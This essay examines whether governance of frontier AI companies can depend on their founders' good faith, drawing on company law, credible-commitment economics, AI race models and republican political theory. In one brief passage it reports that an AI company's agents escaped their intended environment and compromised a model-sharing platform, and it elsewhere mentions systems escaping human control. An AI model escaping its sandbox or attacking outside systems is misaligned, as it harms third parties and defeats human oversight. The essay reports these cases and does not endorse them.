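# Can the governance of advanced AI rest on the good faith of its leaders? Arguments and evidence from founder-led AI companies

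## What good faith means, and which companies and leaders are in question

Frontier AI companies are the handful that develop the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. At most of them, a founder still holds the top office or controls the votes. Many of the restraints on these companies are promises their leaders made, such as mission statements, written safety policies and pledges signed jointly with competitors. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which no law or contract obliges the company to keep. When CBS News broadcast the interview behind *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* in November 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their models for safety, so the companies and their leaders largely had to police themselves. How well that works depends partly on the good faith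 of a few people, two of whom have publicly warned against leaving the matter to them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spoke at a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco in June 2023. According to Analytics India Magazine, the journalist Emily Chang remarked on how much power he had and asked, "Why should we trust you?" Altman answered: "You shouldn't. No one person should be trusted here." Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* includes his reasons, which were that he had no shares with extra votes, the board could fire him, and the governance of the technology belonged to "humanity as a whole". So he was advising people to trust a mechanism, the board, instead of him. TIME's *CEO of the Year* (2023) treated the remark as part of Altman's case that OpenAI took its responsibilities seriously. By then the board had fired him and he had returned. Fortune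 (2024) reported that he said of the firing, "The board did that," when he spoke at Davos the following January.

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with decisions about AI "being made by a few companies, by a few people". When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg (2025) reproduced the exchange in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. He proposed regulation as the remedy. A few months later, he said on an Indian podcast that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and Fortune (2026) quoted him on the "certain randomness" in who ends up running these companies.

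Such remarks are easy to make, and a leader who disclaims trust may well become more trusted for it. Critics have accused Anthropic of "safety theater". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, read one of the company's public warnings as an attempt to frighten legislators into passing rules that would crush open-source competitors. Amodei denied the charge of theater, and Altman had called a similar accusation in 2023 intellectually dishonest. Outsiders cannot determine what either man privately intends, which is a large part of why it is difficult to base governance on good faith.

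### Three meanings of one phrase

In ordinary speech, leaders act in good faith towards the public if they mean what they have said about serving it and honestly try to do so. Contract lawyers use the phrase to mean keeping to the spirit of an agreement as well as its letter. If a company promises to test every new model before release, then skips the tests for a far stronger system by calling it an "update" to an old one, it has kept to the wording of its promise but acted in bad faith towards everyone who relied on it. Company law gives the phrase a third, much narrower meaning.

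*Companies Act 2006, Section 172* (2006) requires a British director to do whatever he or she believes, in good faith, will best "promote the success of the company" to the advantage of its members, who in an ordinary company are the shareholders. In doing so, the director must have regard to other matters, including long-term consequences, employees, the community, the environment and the company's reputation. The government's notes, *Commentary on Individual Duties* (2006), leave it to the director's good faith judgment what counts as success, so that courts do not second-guess business strategy, but add that lip service to the listed matters is not enough. The law firm Hogan Lovells advises clients that a director may harm the environment without breaching the duty, provided the director weighed that harm with everything else and honestly concluded that the action would best promote the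 company's success. According to *Company law and corporate governance*, by the law firm Russell-Cooke, directors owe the duty to the company and the right of action belongs to the company, so members of the public whom the decision injures cannot sue for breach of it.

Scholars disagree about how far a company's interest should be defined by its shareholders' interests. Attenborough, in *Misreading the Directors’ Fiduciary Duty of Good Faith*, argues that it was a mistake to reduce the older common-law idea of the company's interest to whatever its shareholders want, and that this older law still guides how courts read the section. Even on that broader reading, the director's duty is to the company, not to the world at large.

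The directors of DeepMind, the British AI laboratory that Google owns, declare in a one-page statement covering 2024, *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, that they "acted in good faith" and aimed for the company to do well over the long term. The mission to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity" comes near the end, under a heading about reputation, community and environment. Under the Act, the company's success is meant to benefit its members. *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the company's entry in the official Companies House register, lists a single active controller, a holding company with at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors.

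A director at such a laboratory might have to decide whether to release a model that would earn a great deal but slightly raise the chance that somebody builds a biological weapon. Suppose the director studies the risk assessment, considers the community and the company's reputation, and sincerely concludes that release is best for the company over the long run. That satisfies the legal duty. But if the director had been telling the public that humanity's benefit came first, without ever meaning to put it first, the same decision was made in good faith towards the company and in bad faith towards the public. There is no evidence that DeepMind's directors did anything of the kind, but nobody could tell from a statement like theirs if they had.

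British law offers a way to bring the two closer. If a company's purposes include something other than its members' benefit, section 172 ties the director's duty to those purposes, and the official notes confirm that any company may adopt "unselfish" objectives that prevail over the members' interests. A mission sentence on a website or in an annual statement does not obviously have that effect. Even when a company has adopted such a purpose, under the notes the director still decides, in good faith, what the purpose is and how far it overrides the members' interests.

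### A sincere leader who breaks a pledge

Leaders of AI companies act in good faith, in the sense most useful for judging them, when they sincerely intend to do what they have said and to serve the purpose they have stated. Good faith is different from competence, since an honest person can misjudge a risk. It is also different from power, which is the ability to follow through, and from legitimacy, which is the right to decide on other people's behalf.

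A leader can be sincere and still break a commitment. Suppose a founder has pledged not to release any model above a certain level of danger until particular safeguards exist, and a less careful competitor is weeks away from releasing one. After honest reflection, the founder decides that the world will be safer if their more careful company stays ahead, and releases such a model without the safeguards.

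The founder meets one part of the definition of good faith by serving the stated purpose as he or she understood it, but fails another by not doing what he or she had said. The release may not have broken the spirit of the pledge if everyone understood that the pledge would lapse once a competitor moved first. The founder would have little trouble meeting a company-law duty of the British kind. But the founder could be wrong about the competitor's schedule or the company's own model, and anyone who stands to gain from winning has a strong incentive to find the argument for release convincing. Even if the founder was right, Cooper's question would remain, because nobody had authorised one person to take that risk for everyone else. Outsiders also could not distinguish this founder from a cynical one who wanted the revenue, because both would release the same model and give the same explanation.

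In the opposite case, a leader wants to keep a promise but lacks the power to do so. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in an organisation under constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Amodei conceded the same month that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". In September he published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the advance of their most powerful models. Umoh (2026) noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits he proposed depend on the whole industry coordinating, not on Anthropic acting alone. This could be evasion or an accurate account of how little one company can do, and neither reading requires Amodei to be insincere.

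### Boards, parents and frameworks

A company's board of directors has legal authority over the company, including the power to hire and fire its chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so whoever holds most of the votes can usually choose the board. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is the legal obligation to put another's interests first when managing something on their behalf. The duty in section 172 is one example.

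Two legal forms aim to widen the range of interests that directors serve. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without owners that must pursue a charitable purpose and controls a business beneath it. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. This balancing requirement leaves directors considerable discretion.

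A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it then requires. Who makes the decisions under the policy matters as much as what it says. At OpenAI, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer such a decision to the board.

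### The five companies

**OpenAI.** Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned that into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26%, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Altman is chief executive and sits on the Foundation's board. The Foundation's stake and its rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes'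 *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The charity that supervises the business therefore has a very large interest in its profits.

**DeepMind.** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the laboratory in London in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later. It now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he handed over daily operations and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to messages to staff published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who joined in DeepMind's early days, now leads it and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. DeepMind is the only one of the five companies that no founder now runs or controls.

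**Anthropic.** Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees, including his sister Daniela, started Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI. It is a public benefit corporation with Amodei as chief executive, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The founders kept 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, appoints four of the seven directors.

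**Meta.** Mark Zuckerberg founded the company as Facebook in 2004 with fellow students at Harvard. He is still its chairman and chief executive. Outside shareholders own most of the stock, but his class of shares gives him a majority of the votes. Meta has no nonprofit parent and is not a public benefit corporation.

**xAI.** Musk founded xAI in 2023, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). By late March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left (The Next Web, 2026, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*). SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June, and a shareholder group soon complained to the US securities regulator that the filing had not mentioned these departures (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*).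 Musk, the chief executive, held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the listing (Axios, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*). The AI business was renamed SpaceXAI in July. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

### The question to ask of each restraint

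Nobody can inspect a leader's intentions, so it makes more sense to ask whether a promised restraint would still hold if the leader changed their mind, was replaced, or was outvoted.

A change of mind is the plainest of these tests. Economists call a commitment credible when the promiser would be worse off breaking it than keeping it, so others can expect the promiser to keep it even after the enthusiasm fades. OpenAI's framework leaves the release decision with Altman. If he came to think the safeguards were excessive, the formal obstacle would be the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, though it is uncertain whether the committee would use that authority against the chief executive.

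DeepMind has already changed leaders. Any promise that relied on Hassabis's word now depends on Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, unless someone wrote it into a contract or the company's constitution. Anthropic's trust is meant to outlast particular leaders, but it still depends on its trustees, and Frazier called choosing them "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

A leader risks being outvoted mainly when trying to keep a promise that the owners find expensive. Zuckerberg and Musk hardly face this risk, because their votes outweigh everyone else's. Other shareholders could not vote down a costly safety promise that either of them made, or vote to restore it if he later dropped it.

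## The argument that good intentions are not enough, premise by premise

James Madison argued against relying on rulers' good intentions in *The Federalist 51* (1788), a defense of the proposed American constitution. He wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," and added that if angels governed men, nobody would need to control the government either. Madison wanted to divide power among several offices and give each holder a personal motive to resist the others. He called this "supplying by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives", and thought it applied to private affairs as well as public ones.

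Nothing in this requires leaders to be wicked. Whoever designs an institution does not know who will run it in twenty years, so the design has to cope with a bad leader even if the present one is good. Applied to frontier AI companies, the argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot verify a leader's intentions.
2. Intentions change, and so do the people in office.
3. Rivals, funders and owners constrain even a sincere leader.
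4. Even a sincere and able leader lacks the standing to decide for everyone.

Someone who rejects one of these can still accept the conclusion because of another. The complaint about standing, for example, would remain even if every leader kept every promise. The conclusion is only that promises about AI need some backing besides the goodwill of the people who make them. It does not follow that boards or laws will do better, since those fail too.

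### Outsiders cannot verify a leader's intentions

In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company to raise money for their research, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a long, unhappy email. OpenAI (2024) published it while fighting a lawsuit by Musk, and Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* also includes the central passages.

Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgments fully "because we don't understand your cost function", meaning that they could not tell what he was trying to achieve or what he would give up for it. They asked whether building artificial general intelligence (AGI) was truly his main motivation, and noted that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. OpenAI had an interest in choosing emails that embarrassed Musk, but this passage is unflattering to its own chief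 executive, so there is less reason to suspect selective publication here. If Sutskever and Brockman could not work out Altman's motives after working with him for nearly two years, a regulator or a newspaper reader has little hope of doing so.

They also criticized themselves, admitting that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions and kept them from pressing the question of control. So leaders may not fully understand their own motives.

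Public statements are not much help in judging a leader's motives. When Amodei proposed new AI regulation in September 2026, the technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, but that the moves "would be good for his business over the long-term" (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). If Baker was right on both counts, an outsider can learn almost nothing from the proposal about which motive mattered more.

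The natural reply is that people trust doctors and suppliers every day based on their records, without being able to see into their minds. Reputation also gives insincere leaders a selfish reason to keep their promises, because those who break them may lose staff and customers.

Economists have studied this mechanism closely in kings who borrowed money. In simple models of repeated dealings, the prospect of borrowing again is enough to make a king repay. But North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two situations in which it was not enough. When a war threatened a ruler's survival, he valued future credit much less than the money he could keep by defaulting. And when a ruler found a second source of funds, he no longer needed the first. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger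 scale. North and Weingast conclude that rulers have "very seldom" made their commitments believable through responsible behaviour alone.

An AI company that is running out of money, or about to fall behind for good, is in roughly the position of the king at war. Its leader may have kept many promises by then, but mostly when keeping them was easy, which reveals little about the leader's sincerity. Suppose an observer initially thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that sincere leaders keep easy promises 99% of the time and cynical leaders 95%. After the leader keeps ten of these promises, the observer should put the chance of sincerity at only about 60%. If the leader instead keeps one hard promise, of a kind that sincere leaders keep 80% of the time and cynical leaders 10%, the estimate should rise from 50% to 89%. The percentages are invented, but whatever the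 exact figures, the promises that were hard to keep are the ones to look for in a track record.

Leaders do sometimes take precautions that hurt their companies, but these are rarely clear evidence of good faith. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pause must have hurt the company in some way, but a cynical leader who feared lawsuits might have done the same.

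So the premise is too strong as stated, because outsiders can learn something about a leader from the sacrifices he or she makes. But they cannot learn enough in advance about the most important case, in which the leader would have to hold back the most powerful system yet built while a competitor goes ahead. No AI leader has a track record in that situation, and by the time one does, it may be too late for outsiders to act on it.

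### Intentions change, and so do the people in office

The other half of the 2017 email concerned Musk. In a message the week before, he had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to perhaps sixteen people, which would leave him with about a quarter of the influence. He had also told his colleagues that he did not want to control the final AGI.

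Without accusing Musk of lying, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that as the company came closer to AGI he might choose to keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". They therefore thought it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", especially when they could create one that avoided the possibility. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough, and the negotiation ended. He later founded xAI, where he controls nearly all the votes. This makes their worry look reasonable, though it does not prove that he would have kept control of OpenAI.

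A sincere person can fail to do what he now intends even if his values never change. This is less obvious than the usual explanation, that power corrupts. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a policymaker who wants exactly what the public wants, knows the effect of every decision, and always chooses the best action available at the time. The public can still end up worse off than under a fixed rule.

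"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where the best outcome is that nobody builds houses. If people were sure that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, a government that cares about its citizens will protect them. So they build the houses, and then army engineers build the levees. Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, everyone would gain if anybody could copy it freely, but inventors who expect the government to allow that have less reason to invent.

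In both cases the promise was the best policy when the government made it, but no longer was once people had acted. Kydland and Prescott argue that even a later decision-maker who considers the whole future goes wrong, because nothing makes that person count how expectations of the decision affected what people did earlier. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it unsurprising that citizens complain about a greedy despot or that people with conflicting goals quarrel, but economists were surprised that the problem could arise without either.

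The founder who pledged to withhold dangerous models until safeguards existed could fall into the same trap, even without a competitor close behind. Investors and customers suspect that once they have spent enough money, the founder will find it too painful to disappoint them, so they spend it. When the dangerous model arrives, withholding it would hurt many people who had relied on its release, and a founder who cares about people has to weigh that. The founder releases the model for reasons that are sincere and, at that moment, perhaps even sound. If everyone had known from the start that the founder would be unable to release it, the investors would have planned differently.

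The theory is weaker when applied to AI because Kydland and Prescott's policymaker knows how the world works, whereas AI developers often discover that they were wrong about what their models can do. A rule that nobody can revise may come to forbid something harmless or permit something terrible. This is a good reason to let somebody revise the rules, but a much weaker reason to let the person who made the promise release himself from it.

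Another reply is that founders stay for a long time, as Zuckerberg has at Meta. A founder who expects to be in charge for decades has more reason to think about distant consequences than a hired executive on a five-year contract. This is a fair point about turnover, but it doesn't solve the flood-plain problem, which can arise even when the same person stays in charge. Long tenure is also a risk when nobody can remove the leader, because nobody can then correct a change of mind. And founders do eventually leave, as Hassabis's handover and the departures from xAI show.

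Even if each leader is likely to act well, the chance that all of them do can be low. Suppose that six companies can build dangerous systems, and that each leader has a 90% chance of acting well while in office. If those chances are independent, the probability that all six act well is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If each company then changes leaders once, twelve people have to act well, and the probability falls to about 28%.

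The 53% figure rests on the assumption that the six leaders fail independently. But they face the same rivals and often the same investors, so they will tend to fail together. If their conduct were perfectly correlated, all six would act well 90% of the time and all six would act badly the other 10%. If their failures never coincided, all six would act well only 40% of the time. One lapse can also cause the next, because a reckless release by one company puts pressure on the other five. Successors are not random draws either, since owners choose them and may be looking for more caution or for less. Finally, the calculation matters only for harms that a single careless company can cause. Helping somebody build a pathogen is probably one of them, but a gradual loss of jobs is not.

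The premise seems right for promises that have to last through several generations of models and a change of chief executive, though a founder's stated intention is decent evidence that a promise will be kept for six months.

### Rivals, funders and owners constrain even a sincere leader

Leaders of AI companies concede this point more readily than any other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial pressure can set off a "race to the bottom" that makes AI more dangerous. His fellow Anthropic founder Jack Clark told CNN that the company was driving a car in which "all I have is a gas pedal", as Quartz (2026) reported. Anthropic could in fact stop training new models tomorrow, but it can't make everyone else stop, and that affects how much good stopping would do.

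A simple calculation separates the leader's sincerity from the leader's situation. A leader has pledged to delay a dangerous release, and keeps the pledge if

w(1 − r)H + P > C

Here *w* is how much the leader cares about other people, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as about the company). *H* is the harm the world avoids if nobody releases such a system. *r* is the chance that a rival releases one anyway, so the leader's restraint prevents that harm only with probability 1 − *r*. *P* is the penalty for breaking the pledge, and *C* is what the company loses by delaying. With *H* at 100 and *C* at 30, the results are as follows.

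| Concern for others (w) | Chance a rival releases anyway (r) | Penalty (P) | Left-hand side | Pledge to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | Holds |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 | Breaks |
| 1 | 0.8 | 15 | 35 | Holds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | Breaks |

The leader has the same good faith in the top two rows. Only the leader's expectation of what a competitor will do changes, and that is enough to make the leader break the pledge. At *r* = 0.8, only a penalty above 10 would make the leader keep it.

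The bottom row shows that good faith does matter. Without a penalty, a leader who cares fully about others holds out until the chance of a rival's release reaches 70%, while one who cares half as much holds out only until it reaches 40%. But as that chance approaches certainty, the term containing *w* approaches zero, however large *w* is.

Under the formula, a rival's release wipes out all the benefit of restraint, which is probably too pessimistic. One reckless release may be less dangerous than two, and a leader who holds back may persuade others to do the same. The formula is also too optimistic about owners. If they have the power to dismiss the leader, they may do so over a delay, and the leader's concern for others would then no longer affect the company's decisions.

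A leader who intends to keep the pledge ought to welcome a large *P*. It does the leader no harm as long as the promise holds, and it gives rivals a reason to expect restraint. This is the main idea in the theory of credible commitment, and North and Weingast's history is the classic illustration. In 1604–05 the English Crown took a forced loan of £111,891, nominally for one year. More than £20,000 of it was still outstanding in December 1609. By the 1610s, the Crown could not borrow at rates it was willing to pay. After the revolution of 1688, it needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and government borrowing increased more than tenfold in nine years. Other things were changing in England too, but it is difficult to explain such a jump unless this limit on the Crown had made lenders much more confident of repayment.

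This argument is harder to apply to an AI company's promises about safety. Parliament could refuse the Crown, and it represented wealthy people, the kind who lent to it. Investors in an AI company are in a similar position, with contracts and usually votes, but the people to whom its leader has made those promises generally have neither. Leaders will therefore probably bind themselves first to the people whose money they need.

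In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

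When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one cuts safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra risk of a disaster if it wins. With *n* teams, enmity *e*, and capability ranging from 0 to μ, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if the fraction exceeds 1. If μ = 1 and enmity is at its full level of 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose full safety and there is no risk, while five teams still run a 60% risk.

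In this model, a leader who sincerely believes that a rival would misuse AGI has high enmity (*e*), even without hating the rival. In the 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Amodei's essay raises the concern that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Such fears may be well founded, but they push a leader to cut corners just as greed would, and a leader who worries more about humanity may feel them more strongly.

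The AI case also differs from Madison's here. He wanted rivals because each could block the others, for instance with a veto. OpenAI cannot veto an Anthropic model. Its main recourse is to release a better model sooner, so competition makes the companies ambitious without giving them a way to block each other.

The best objection to this is that leaders can talk to each other. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary. According to Umoh, by September Altman was suggesting that the companies were already discussing collective action.

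The formula above gives some support to this objection. Suppose there are only two leaders, both with *w* = 1 and neither facing a penalty. If each is sure that the other will wait, then *r* is 0, and both wait because 100 is more than 30. If each is sure that the other will release, then *r* is 1 and neither waits. Either expectation leads the leaders to fulfill it, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to wait.

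*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes the Davos exchange, reaches a similar result in a fuller model. Two firms develop a technology that may permanently end both firms' profits, and neither can be sure that the other is rational enough ever to stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes small.

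*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Even firms that care only about profit will restrain themselves if the danger is large enough compared with the gains from racing. If the danger is small compared with those gains, they race, and in between either outcome is possible. Firms that also care about society's losses find restraint easier to sustain. Good faith therefore helps, but self-interest can produce restraint without it when the danger is large enough.

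These models include only two firms and assume that both know how the danger grows with the technology, which real companies do not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that when the winner gains a large advantage, competitors keep racing however big the shared catastrophe would be. Which model fits depends on whether coming second in AI means a smaller profit or permanent defeat, and people in the industry disagree about that.

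The two papers also differ on openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes their race more dangerous. With two teams at full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own capability. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up in response when a rival does. Real companies can react too, so the later result seems the better guide, at least where someone can check what a rival is building in private.

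Outside the models, a pause also faces financial and political obstacles. Roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, when four leading companies endorsed a possible pause, Olson reported that global markets dipped on the Monday. That month, Axios quoted the US administration's answer as "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

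Sincere leaders could therefore coordinate, and the premise would be wrong if it meant that they are helpless. But to coordinate, each leader needs a reason to believe the others, and sincerity that nobody else can observe does not provide one. The objection therefore supports the need for inspection and penalties, which is more or less what the premise was meant to establish.

### Nobody gave these leaders the standing to decide for everyone

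In an autumn 2026 interview, Altman explained how OpenAI's approach to strict safeguards differed from Anthropic's. He believed the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. This view is defensible, and societies make similar trades about cars and alcohol. Austin (2026) responded in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice."

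People who accept a leader's sincerity also object to concentrated power. Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere but said, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed with him about the race to the bottom, but still objected to entrusting one executive with so much power, particularly one whose company was winning the race he proposed to slow.

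The philosopher Philip Pettit developed this intuition into a theory in *Republicanism* (1997). For Pettit, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he ever uses it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because he can only hope that the master stays kind and has no way to hold him to it. Sutskever and Brockman's objection was similar. They worried about what the structure would allow Musk to do "if you chose to".

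Pettit objects to power whose holders do not have to answer to the people it affects, so his standard does not condemn everyone who is able to harm someone else. Any driver could run over a pedestrian, but a driver who does so answers to a court and did not write the traffic laws. On this reading, the question for an AI leader is who could stop a decision or demand an explanation for it, whatever the leader's character.

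The hardest objection to meet is that the public already accepts private decisions in other industries. Nobody votes for the heads of airlines or drug companies, although their decisions affect the safety of millions. Anyone who makes the argument has to explain why AI should be different.

Part of the answer is that those executives decide within limits set by public bodies. A drug company chooses which compounds to develop, but in the United States it cannot sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. Aircraft makers need certification before their planes carry passengers. It would be odd to treat the public's acceptance of executive discretion under these checks as consent to discretion without them. Passengers also choose to fly, whereas a weapon that a chatbot helped build could kill people who have never used a chatbot.

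Surveys from 2026 suggest that Americans have not extended the same acceptance to AI. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Key finding*, a summary of Pew Research Center polling, that few have confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, a TIME opinion article, that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's interest. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% held that view. Austin cites surveys in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed progress.

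People seem to distrust the companies more than the technology. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, an improvement on the month before. An even larger share used it weekly. People evidently use and like products without wanting the people who make them to set the rules. Navigator Research also found that many trusted neither political party on AI, so people who distrust executives do not automatically trust politicians.

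Polls undercut the claim that the public has tacitly accepted the present arrangement. They cannot settle who has the right to decide, because a mandate depends on election rather than popularity.

A leader might reply that somebody has to decide, and that no procedure exists by which humanity could authorise anyone. That is true, and it excuses a leader who makes a decision because nobody else will, but not one who keeps the decision once someone with a better claim is able to take it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and proposes principles for legislation. An executive who asks for such a requirement is in a stronger position than one who offers only willingness, although asking does not give the executive authority in the meantime.

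The premise also applies to fewer decisions than its wording suggests. Most decisions at an AI company, such as the price of a subscription or the tone of a chatbot, need no more public authority than similar decisions at any other firm. The premise applies to decisions that could do grave and irreversible harm to people who never agreed to the risk. A clear example is the decision to train a system that might escape human control, a possibility Altman has acknowledged.

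## The case for relying on leaders

Someone who accepts much of the argument so far can still prefer a trusted leader to a board or a rulebook, because boards and rulebooks also fail. Demis Hassabis came to roughly this view after years of negotiating with Google over DeepMind's independence. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, in March 2026. Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

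### Rules written years ahead put the lines in the wrong places

Hassabis argues that people who write rules years in advance set the wrong limits, because they have to guess which dangers will matter. He concludes that somebody has to use judgment when the time comes, preferably a person who understands the technology and cares what happens.

DeepMind's own health business, which worked with British hospitals, made a promise with this flaw. Its website said that patients' data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its breast-screening project then planned to use a Google cloud service. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), a group of outsiders the company had invited to scrutinise it, remarked that some people might think it was already breaking its promise. The panel also noted that many large companies chose Google's cloud because it was so secure.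 Read literally, the promise ruled out a sensible way to protect the scans, though patients presumably feared something else, such as Google using their records for advertising.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, explain that gaps like this are unavoidable because a contract that covered every situation would cost far too much to write. Whoever owns the asset holds the "residual rights" of control, which are all the rights the contract does not assign. If a publisher hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies and later wants a second print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the press decides whether to do it. Similarly, when an AI model turns out to have an ability that nobody anticipated, whoever controls the company decides what to do about it. More detailed rules can make such decisions rarer but cannot eliminate them, and to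 that extent Hassabis is right.

Grossman and Hart also argue that a company that buys another cannot commit to intervening only in certain ways, because the residual rights it acquires are by definition the ones nobody could specify in advance. Alphabet owns DeepMind, so it can take back any discretion it leaves to Hassabis, who heads the laboratory. Anyone who relied on his judgment was also relying on Alphabet not to override it.

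The theory also leaves out the public. Grossman and Hart assume that once the unexpected has happened, the two parties can bargain at no cost. The publisher may have to pay the printer more, but the second run goes ahead if it is worth doing. But people who might die in an epidemic cannot bargain with an AI company over the release of a model.

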